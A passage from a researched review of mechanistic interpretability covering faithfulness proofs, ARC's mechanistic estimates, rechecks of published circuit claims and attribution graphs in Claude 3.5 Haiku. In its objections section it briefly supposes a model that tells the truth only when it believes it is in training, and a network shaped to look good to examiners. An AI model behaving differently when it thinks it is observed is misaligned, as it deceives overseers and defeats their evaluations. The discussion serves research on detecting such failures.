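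| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | B, A, A |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of parts breaks it | A, A XOR B |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | B |

The second example shows why removing parts one at a time can mislead. Removing either copy of A alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a circuit that works. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding parts can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful, a simple one-at-a-time search is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit.

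The last two circuits in the table share no components, yet both match the network on every possible input. So even proving that a circuit is faithful on every input doesn't solve the identifiability problem that Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks. The method also works only on networks small enough for current verifiers. Hadad and colleagues tested it on small vision networks and expect it to work on larger ones as verifiers improve.

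### Checking every step of an algorithm

Neither kind of proof directly checks the intermediate steps of a proposed algorithm. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out four requirements, or axioms, that do. Researchers first have to supply two translations, one that reads the network's activity as the algorithm's symbols and one that turns symbols back into activity. The axioms then require the following to hold on all but a small fraction ε of inputs:

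- Given the network's own previous value, each step of the algorithm produces the network's next value.
- The algorithm, run from the input up to any step, produces the network's value at that step.
- Replacing one step of the network with the algorithm's version leaves the answer unchanged.
- Replacing everything up to a given step leaves the answer unchanged.

The checks on whole chains are necessary because errors can accumulate here too. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the chain could be wrong on as many as 50%. With twenty such steps, the chain could be wrong on every input, so the checks on single steps guarantee nothing about it. According to Palumbo and colleagues, a well-known study of a network that does modular addition gave evidence for the single steps but not for the chain.

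They checked the axioms on that network and on a small transformer of their own, which decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables. In their account, the first part of the model reads the clauses and the second part tries different true-or-false assignments to the variables, of which there are at most 32. They could not explain the second part from its attention patterns, so they fitted decision trees to it with a program. They report that both accounts satisfy the axioms.

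This is statistical evidence from test inputs, not a proof. But it checks individual steps, which causal scrubbing and interchange interventions don't, because they compare only final outputs. Its weakness is that a complicated enough translation could compute the step itself, much as Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps did.

### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI alignment and funded the compact proofs project, has moved away from strict proof. It looks for mechanistic estimates of a network's performance, which are deduced from its structure but not guaranteed to be correct. An early example, Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), takes a model that finds the largest of several numbers and estimates the average probability it assigns to the right answer.

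The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that the group has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but offers the rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. In its example, each number below 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 even and 480 odd. Sampling assumes that the rest are similar, so its estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate might instead treat each unchecked number as a coin flip, with an expected score of zero. The checked numbers then add only their own total of 40, and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, which is almost zero. It could be badly wrong if the coin-flip assumption is wrong, but it doesn't rely on the checked numbers being typical.

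The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a set of tiny trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters for testing such methods. One way the Center judges an estimate is to compare its squared error with the error from using the same amount of computation to run the network on random inputs. The Center conjectures that, given suitable advice about the network, some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as this sampling.

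The other is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to chance. A check with a 1 in 2 chance of coming out as it did adds one bit, and one with a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11. The total is the bits from all the checks in the explanation, plus the bits of surprise that remain about the network's accuracy given the explanation. The Center calls a network fully understood if this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network.

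### A network with ten parameters

The smallest network that the Center works through reads two numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It has two hidden neurons, which it updates after each number, and it gives a wrong answer about once in 13,000 tries.

The Center built a version by hand that is always right and shows the idea most clearly. After the network processes both numbers, the first neuron holds the second number minus the first, or 0 if that is negative. The other neuron holds the first number minus the second, again with 0 in place of a negative result. With inputs 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the network outputs the first position. With 3 and 1, they hold 0 and 2, and it outputs the second.

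The trained network does nearly the same thing. Its choice depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and a₀ and a₁ are positive. The plane of possible inputs is divided into six regions, each with its own values of a₀ and a₁. In four regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger, because the larger one always favours the right answer. In the other two, either input can be larger, so the coefficients have to be almost equal. They match to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

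The errors come from this small mismatch. In each of the two regions, the network's boundary differs from the correct one, x₀ = x₁, by an angle of about half of 1/2,048 radians. The two slivers together cover 1/2,048 radians out of a full circle of 2π:

error rate ≈ 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. It takes only a few calculations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to be as precise.

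| Check | Surprise |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten parameters, and whether each of four weights is above or below 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in two regions | about 22 bits |
| Total | about 40 bits |

The estimate is almost exact, so the accuracy adds no further surprise. The Alignment Research Center says that 40 bits "plausibly matches" the optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. This is reasonable, but nobody measured how many bits training used, so the claim of full understanding depends partly on a guess.

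### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every region works only for very small networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The next network has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The Center used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every case separately. Its estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling, and it considers the network more or less fully understood, though it is less confident about this network than about the first.

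The third network has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The Center looked for features in this network and found that neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. If the inputs are 3, 5 and 4, the two neurons hold approximately 0 and 3, then 3 and 2, then 5 and 0, and their sum is always the maximum so far. Three more neurons use this to compute what the maximum would be with one particular number left out, which is useful because the maximum without the largest number is the second-largest. The Center then built a network by hand that does this for all ten positions and is right 99% of the time.

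The hand-built network shows that the method can solve the task, but not that the trained network uses it throughout. It has 22 hidden neurons, while the trained network has 16, and the Center couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to it. The other 11 neurons in the trained network are mostly more densely connected, and the errors in the approximate descriptions get worse as the neurons get more complicated. Many studies would still count named features and a working imitation as a successful explanation. Olah and colleagues, for example, offered a hand-built circuit as evidence for their account of curve detectors.

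The Center doesn't count this explanation as adequate because it can't use it to produce an estimate of the accuracy that is competitive with sampling. That is a high standard, since a thousand random sequences would typically give the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. The Center has publicly challenged other researchers to match sampling on this network. Readers who took up the challenge soon described more of the neurons, in one case with a simple formula that closely fitted four of them. But these descriptions came largely from watching the network run, and the challenge is to deduce the accuracy from the weights.

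### Estimates for random networks

The Center has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a network with random weights on random noise, without running the network. They start with a statistical description of the inputs and calculate from the weights how each layer changes it. The description consists of averages, variances and correlations, and higher-order terms for departures from a bell curve.

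For a network n neurons wide and an error of about ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Their best method takes time proportional to n/ε². They prove this for a fixed number of layers, a small enough ε, and neurons whose response is a polynomial. In experiments with ordinary neurons and a width of 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10–100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The method was particularly good at rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it had a typical error under 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which that many samples would almost always miss.

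The method relies on the weights being random, because it assumes that activity stays close to a bell curve. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimate as training adds structure to the network, and the group expects this to be much harder. It has also opened a public contest on random networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that the networks would grow from 8 layers to 32 and that total prizes would exceed $150,000.

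Even if this succeeds, it may not show what any part of a network does. The method produces a number without identifying any features, and the Center says its approach is perhaps not "interpretability".

### Objections and replies

One objection is that proving what a network does requires more than understanding it. Gross and colleagues understood their networks well and could see that the small errors didn't build up, but they could not prove it without a lot of computation. Mechanistic estimates are largely a response to this problem, since they allow unproved assumptions, such as treating two quantities as independent. However, an estimate can be badly wrong without any warning. The Center conjectures that when an assumption fails, some structure in the network explains why and can be added to the estimate. This conjecture is hardest to test on the large trained networks where it matters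 most.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former researcher at the Center, objects that some facts have no real explanation. For example, a language model puts "Obama" after "Barack" because people do. But if researchers may accept some regularities without explaining them, they might also accept that the model always behaves well when tested, which is what they ought to explain. A 2026 reply from the Center clarifies which facts need explaining. Simple facts about the outside world can come from data, but everything that follows from computation alone needs an explanation, such as how much losing the queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning.

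Another objection is that accuracy on a fixed set of inputs is a narrow thing to prove. Two networks can be equally accurate for different reasons, and a proof of their accuracy doesn't show what any component does. Gross and colleagues point out that the same kind of proof works for any score that researchers can define exactly. But researchers still have to specify the inputs, which is easy for four numbers between 0 and 63 and very hard for everything people might type into a chatbot. *A Mike's-Eye View* accepts that researchers would have to learn about such inputs from samples. It argues that this is safe because nature has not been shaped to look good to examiners, whereas training may have shaped the network to do so. But a member of the Center's staff conceded in the discussion of *Obstacles* that no realistic application to alignment can avoid the problem of specifying inputs, and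 the group has spent little time on it.

The proponents also hope that if they know why a network is accurate, they can predict when it will stop being accurate. *Returning to ARC*, by the Center's executive director, gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. No experiment has yet shown a mechanistic estimate detecting this kind of failure.

The most serious objection is that these methods have not scaled. More pragmatic researchers would rather understand large models partially than tiny ones completely. The Center replies that language models easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so anyone who hopes to understand language models fully must first be able to explain a network with a few hundred parameters. It also hopes to find the explanations automatically during training, and doesn't expect people to write them by hand. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges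 that the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of using a network's structure to improve an estimate.

The Center's executive director describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a network computes has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. If it fails, he says, there is a good chance of knowing within 6–12 months.

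## Which claims about circuits changed when others checked them?

Researchers have rechecked several well-known claims about circuits, with very different results. The cases below are among the most instructive and are not a random sample, so we can't estimate a failure rate from them.

### Two algorithms for combining shuffles

Shuffling a few cards twice has the same effect as some single shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small one-hidden-layer networks to take two shuffles as input and output the equivalent single shuffle. Mathematicians call this operation multiplication in a permutation group. The main experiments used five cards, which have 120 possible shuffles. Three cards have only six, enough to show how the proposed algorithms work.

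Chughtai and colleagues claimed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. For example, three cards can be placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Swapping two cards flips the triangle, and moving all three round turns it by 120°. A 2×2 matrix can describe each movement, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. In their account, the network chooses an answer by multiplying this product by the inverse of each candidate's matrix and adding up the diagonal entries of the result. The total is highest for the right candidate.

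On five cards, two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits and almost all of the variance in the input weights. Removing the part of the hidden activity that matched the product of the larger matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Replacing that part with the exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%. The same pattern appeared in seven different groups. These results show that the hidden layer contains the product, but not how the network calculates it.

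Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found a different algorithm. In their account, the network multiplies matrices only to track whether each shuffle is odd or even. It mostly rules out answers by checking simple facts, such as whether the top card ends up at the bottom.

Positions 1, 2 and 3 run from top to bottom. One neuron takes the position where the first shuffle puts the top card and subtracts the position from which the second shuffle moves a card to the bottom. If the first shuffle swaps the top two cards and the second swaps the bottom two, both numbers are 2, so the difference is 0 and the top card ends up at the bottom. If the difference isn't 0, the top card ends up elsewhere. The neuron passes on only positive values, so the network needs another neuron that subtracts in the opposite order. When either neuron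 fires, the network lowers its scores for the two shuffles that send the top card to the bottom. Nine facts of this kind are enough to identify any shuffle of three cards, and 25 are enough for five cards. The set of shuffles that share such a fact is an example of a coset.

The two algorithms are hard to tell apart from the outputs. Suppose the network scored each candidate by how many cards it puts in the right place:

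| Candidate compared with the right answer | Number of candidates | Matrix score | Cards in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Differs by one swap | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Every card in the wrong place | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The last column is always one more than the matrix score, so both methods rank the candidates identically. The same relation holds for the larger of the two sets of matrices in the five-card networks. Logits that match the matrix formula are therefore equally good evidence that a network counts cosets.

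Stander and colleagues looked for evidence that could distinguish between the accounts. They compared each neuron with all 156 subgroups of the five-card shuffles and found that nearly every neuron was almost constant on each coset of one of those subgroups. Removing the neurons that didn't fit left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. They also replaced the neurons' usual response with the absolute value, so that each neuron would fire on any non-zero difference. This should help if the neurons are checking for zero, while the matrix account doesn't predict any improvement. The loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

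Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then showed in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts were incomplete. They noticed that the matrices also rearrange a small set of points. With three cards, these points are the corners of the triangle, which each flip or turn moves onto one another. For each input, a neuron measures how high one corner lands along a fixed direction. If the triangle is tilted so that its corners are at heights −1, 0 and 1, the heights do the same job as the position numbers in the card example. The neurons therefore consist of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found. Both earlier groups had missed how the neurons fit together. The network needs at least one neuron for every pair of corners, and all of them must measure height in the same direction.

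This also explained why networks learn one set of matrices for five cards much more often than another of the same size. The set they learn more often acts on 5 points and so needs 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 points and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested the coset account and their own by turning each into a compact proof of accuracy. On 100 networks trained on five cards, the proof based on cosets guaranteed an accuracy of 0% every time. The proof based on their own account guaranteed 50.4% on average and took about a third as long as checking every input. Its guarantee was close to 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the others. They inspected the networks and found that 45 didn't fit their account, for example because the neurons measured height in different directions. For the 55 that fit, the guarantee averaged 91.7%.

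Both earlier groups had described single neurons correctly. But all 100 networks had both properties, and the fuller explanation covers only about half of them, so having both properties isn't enough to explain a network. The proofs revealed this gap; the interventions had not. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not work as the coset account says, the effects were still in the same direction. They also warn against reading too much into the 0%, because their translation of the coset account into a proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

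### The clock and the pizza

Addition modulo 12 works like a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. They reported that it places the numbers around circles and adds their angles. On a clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the angle for 1. Nanda and colleagues supported their claim with wave patterns in the transformer's weights and activity, and with ablations.

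Adding angles this way requires the network to multiply coordinates, which attention can do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) prevented this by training transformers with the attention fixed, so that every token always had the same weight. These networks still learned addition modulo 59, apparently by averaging the two points, which gives a point inside the circle.

For 10 and 3, the average is at an angle of 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling the angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. Every pair of numbers that sums to 1 has its average on the same line through the centre, like a pair of opposite pizza slices. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is always at the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same average as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network avoids this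 problem by using several circles on which the numbers are in different orders.

The two algorithms give different logits for a candidate answer c:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula 75%. This network's accuracy also dropped to zero for certain distances between a and b, whereas the accuracy of a network with ordinary attention didn't depend on the distance. By gradually increasing the attention, they produced networks of either kind, and perhaps some hybrids. They concluded that small changes in design can lead networks to learn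 different algorithms from the same data.

One step of the pizza algorithm was still unexplained. Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but this didn't show how. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip and others found that the neurons approximate an integral. Each neuron computes cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), with its own offset φ, and passes on the result only if it is positive. If the offsets are evenly spread and the output weights are suitable waves, the sum over all the neurons is proportional to the pizza formula.

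In two later papers, an overlapping group of researchers disputes that there are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) found that first-layer neurons in both kinds of transformer, and in networks without attention, are close to this sum of two waves. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves usually preserved accuracy.

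They relate this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this. But a neuron can respond to a group of numbers that are neighbours on its circle, and several circles with different orderings together narrow down the answer. McCracken and colleagues present this as a general template and allow that clock and pizza circuits could carry it out in different ways. Their description leaves out the distinction between the two circuits but doesn't refute it.

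Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the clock doesn't occur in practice. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and examined the inputs to all the neurons that share a circle. In both networks, these inputs formed a flat disc, as expected if the network averages the two points. Both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which had been the defining sign of a pizza network.

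They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. The results for fixed and ordinary attention differed only slightly, but the difference was statistically significant. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, without adding or averaging them, formed a doughnut shape instead of a disc. The group counts this as the same family because flattening the doughnut in a particular way gives the disc.

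The comparison of first-layer neurons is strong evidence against the idea that attention gives the MLP a finished sum of angles. It does less to explain why the networks' outputs depend so differently on the distance between a and b, as Zhong and colleagues measured, and a full unification would have to account for that too. The circles and the wave-shaped neurons have held up in every test so far, but whether there are one or two algorithms depends partly on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers. Researchers revised the earlier account by examining whole groups of neurons in many networks and analyzing a step whose inner workings earlier work had not examined.

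### Where a model stores a fact

In 2022 Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They added noise to the model's representation of the subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the normal activity in one place at a time. Restoring the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token was particularly effective at recovering the right answer. When they changed the weights of an MLP in this region, the model gave a new answer. This seemed to confirm that they had found where the fact was stored.

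Many other studies have supported a claim about location by editing the model at that location. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) point out that a successful edit doesn't show whether edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger, whether the edit has to be made there, or whether another place would work better. They therefore edited facts in many layers and compared the success of the edits with the tracing results. The tracing results hardly predicted which layer was best to edit, and edits could succeed in layers where tracing had not located the fact.

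Later checks confirmed that restoring activity in the middle layers brings back the answer, and that editing those layers can change it. But finding where restoration works doesn't establish where editing will work. This is less surprising given that the layers all write to the same residual stream, so a new answer written in one place may override information from another. The important test was to make the same edit, as a control, in places where it wasn't supposed to work.

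### The indirect-object circuit on altered prompts

The algorithm Wang and colleagues proposed for the indirect-object task should fail when both names occur twice, but their brief test of such sentences gave an ambiguous result.

Nainani and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, systematically tested whether a circuit still works on prompts unlike the ones used to find it. They note that researchers had rarely done this, and that the few exceptions, such as checks on the greater-than circuit, were mostly qualitative. They wrote variants of the original prompts in which the indirect object, like the subject, appears more than once, then tested both the full model and the circuit alone on them.

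The model and the circuit could both still do the task. The model used all the same heads on the new prompts, with some extra connections feeding into them. Nainani and colleagues attribute the circuit's success to an effect they call "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject ("John" in the usual example). The circuit still singles out this mention, although both names now occur twice.

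The way researchers test a circuit may contribute to this. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes the heads that detect repeated names only at the second "John". With everything else ablated, those heads can't signal that "Mary" is also repeated, so the circuit avoids a source of interference present in the full model. If so, the circuit succeeds on these prompts partly because of which heads and positions it includes, and its success isn't evidence that the full model gets the answer the same way.

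The list of heads therefore held up better than the algorithm. "Discard any name that occurs twice" is a wrong or at least incomplete description of what the heads do together, even though it fits the original prompts well. Discovering this required inputs on which the algorithm would fail, since more ablations on the original prompts could not have revealed it.

### Curve detectors

Some claims have become stronger with further work. One is Olah and colleagues' claim that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves.

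In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) chose curve-detecting neurons as a test case for the dispute over whether neurons have meanings people can put into words. These neurons suit the purpose because they are only a modest step beyond the edge detectors that most researchers already accepted, and because a program can easily draw curves at any angle and size. Researchers can therefore measure a neuron's response to curves they chose in advance, instead of relying on whichever photographs happen to activate it.

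The follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), compared the original neurons with the version the group had built by hand. The two responded in roughly the same way to drawn curves across a range of angles and curvatures. According to Distill, the online journal that published this work, every vision model the researchers had explored in detail contained curve-detecting neurons.

The handmade network is the most demanding of these tests, because it would have failed if the account had left out anything essential to the response. It doesn't prove that the trained network contains nothing else. The Alignment Research Center found with its 432-parameter network that a handmade version can perform the task without matching most of the original's neurons. The match is more convincing here because the researchers based the handmade weights on the trained ones and compared individual neurons. Although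 the evidence is varied, much of it comes from the same small group of people, so it isn't fully independent.

### Copy suppression

The other claim concerns head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers. It was unclear why training would produce a head that makes the right answer less likely.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) proposed that the head does mainly one thing on all kinds of text. If earlier layers are predicting a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, a model that tends to repeat words might predict "love" again, and the head makes this less likely. In the indirect-object sentences, the name movers are predicting "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head lowers the logit of the right answer. On this account, "negative name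 mover" correctly describes a special case of what the head does.

They supported this with evidence from the head's weights and a test on ordinary web text. When they ablated everything the head does except copy suppression, as they had defined it, about 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained. This is a much harder test than checking the head on sentences chosen for one task, because the definition has to cover what the head does on text that nobody selected to suit it.

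The idea also had some independent support within the project, since McDougall and Conmy found it while studying the head itself and Cody Rushing found it while studying how models compensate for ablated parts. If researchers remove the name movers, earlier layers predict the right answer, "Mary", less strongly, so the head suppresses it less. This explains some of the self-repair in the indirect-object task without assuming that any component serves as a backup. The remaining 23% of the head's effect could come from other things the head does or from copy suppression that doesn't fit the definition exactly.

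## How well supported are the circuits reported in large language models?

Most of the cases above come from small networks or from GPT-2 small. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) looks for circuits in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in a smaller 18-layer research model. Its method produces an attribution graph, which shows the steps that led from one prompt to one output.

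### How an attribution graph is made

Ameisen and colleagues first train a transcoder, a second network that predicts the outputs of the model's MLPs. The transcoder's units are called features, and training penalises it for activating many at once, which tends to make each feature easier to interpret. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

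They then put the transcoder in place of the MLPs and adjust the result to fit one prompt. Wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong, they add the missing amount as an "error node". They also fix each head's attention at its values from the original run. The adjusted replacement now gives exactly the model's output on that prompt, and the effect of one feature on another is simple arithmetic:

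contribution = activity of the earlier feature × weight between the two

Suppose a feature receives 2 × 0.5 from one source, 3 × (−0.2) from another, and 0.4 from an error node. Its total input is 0.8, and it fires if that is above its threshold. Each of these three contributions is an edge in the graph.

A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software removes the nodes with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers label the remaining features, mostly by looking at examples where they are active, and group those that seem to have the same function on the prompt.

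For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". To check this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of one group of features at a time in the original model. Reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group weakened the features for saying "DA", as expected from the graph.

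The graph for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has one route from "sport" and another from "Michael Jordan". Researchers found that suppressing the features on either route greatly reduced the model's preference for "basketball" but had much less effect on the features on the other route. This is good evidence that the routes run in parallel, which the size of either effect alone could not have shown.

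### How closely the graphs match the model

Without the error nodes, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team had left out easy prompts, on which the model was at least 80% confident, so the figure for ordinary text is probably higher. The transcoder for Haiku reproduced the MLPs' outputs less accurately, with a normalised error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. The adjusted replacement always matches the model because the error nodes make up any difference, whatever the features do, so the match isn't evidence for the graph.

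The better evidence comes from changing features and comparing the effects. Ameisen and colleagues ranked pairs of features by how strongly one influences the other in the graph, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation. They also made the same changes in the adjusted replacement and in the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (directions about 37° apart), and the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders matched the model's outputs better but were worse at predicting the size of these later effects, so matching outputs better did not guarantee a better account of the mechanism.

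The checks on individual graphs were more lenient. The team usually changed several features together, looked mainly at whether the effects went in the right direction, and reported the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. They also kept attention fixed, although in a normal run changing one feature could alter where later heads attend. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions from their graphs are much finer than such experiments can test.

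Fixing attention also removes part of the explanation. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. In the older account of induction heads, the model attends to the earlier "Sally" because it came after "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model copied "B" from the correct option, but not how it determined that 1945 was correct. The team's website, Transformer Circuits Thread, lists a July 2025 follow-up on tracing attention through interactions between features.

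Error nodes leave a different gap because they feed into later features but have no inputs. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, for password-stealing software, but the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graphs also omit inactive features. If the model answers a question because something switched off its "can't answer" features, those features don't appear unless a researcher already suspects their role and adds them.

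The published cases are not typical. Ameisen and colleagues chose cases in which attention wasn't crucial, and say that in many others the graphs were "essentially useless" because they don't explain how attention patterns are computed. According to Knowledge Atlas, an online collection of research summaries, only about 25% of prompts gave satisfying insight. That figure measures the researchers' satisfaction, not how often the graphs were right. A graph can give a clear explanation because its errors happen to be in places nobody tested.

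A graph also covers only one prompt. To test whether a "say 'during'" feature works in general, the team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve. The boxes in the simplified diagrams therefore depend on researchers' decisions about which features belong together, and a different prompt may activate different features from the same box.

Reading the weights between features directly might give a more general account, because the weights don't depend on the prompt. But millions of features share the residual stream, and two that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, so a large weight alone is weak evidence that a connection belongs to a circuit. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, concede that their team had earlier suggested, without further evidence,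 that such weights in Haiku were just interference. To study the problem, they trained a one-layer transformer and scored each weight by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps.

### The right output by the wrong route

Even a transcoder that reproduces every output in its training data may work differently from the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) illustrates this with a network that returns the absolute value of each number in a list. The network uses two neurons for each number x, one that outputs x when x is positive and one that outputs −x when x is negative. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these neurons.

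Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this input and produces the whole answer, although the original network has no such feature. Memorising the input lowered the transcoder's penalty on active features, because it needed only one active feature instead of three.

This would mislead someone who used the transcoder to predict the effect of a change. Suppose the extra feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result in all three places. On the repeated input it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If we lower the first number to 0.5, the network returns 0.5, 1, 1, but the extra feature gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, as if each answer depended on all three numbers.

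One possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian (the table of how its outputs respond to small changes in its inputs) as well as its outputs. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature. Olah doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian perfectly in real models, because some of the responses may be side effects of superposition. He presents all of this as preliminary, and the example shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Olah also points out that a transcoder has to match the model after every layer, which leaves it less room to diverge than if it only had to match the final answer.

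Cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent a model's steps more easily, because one feature can write to many layers. Suppose a model works out in one layer whether A and B are both true, and in the next whether that result and C are both true. A transcoder feature in the earlier layer could read A, B and C and write the final answer into the next layer's output. The transcoder would reproduce every layer's output correctly, but its graph would show one step where the model takes two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of failure in a toy model of true-or-false logic, where the transcoder replaced multi-step circuits with sums of one-step circuits.

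Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case in a real model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer version merged these steps, and its graph was easier to read. But if the model does build up its answer over several layers, the graph omitted those steps.

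Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders for features whose incoming and outgoing weights closely match those of a single neuron in the model. In late layers, these "neuron features" accounted for more than half of the transcoders' activity. They were also the only features that corresponded reliably to something in the MLP. The others varied more between training runs, had changed less from their random starting values, and didn't match the MLP's Jacobian. This mismatch with the Jacobian is the warning sign from Olah's toy model, now found in transcoders for language models. If the same is true of the transcoders behind attribution graphs, their most trustworthy features are those researchers could have found by looking at neurons. Models also use structure that neither method yet attributes well, so Piotrowski doesn't conclude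 that neurons explain everything.

### Three accounts of addition

Addition is a useful test case because researchers can try every pair of small numbers instead of guessing what a feature does from a few examples. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their graph for 36 + 59, one route estimates the total at around 92. Another uses a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, giving a total that ends in 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Later features combine the estimate with the last digit to give 95.

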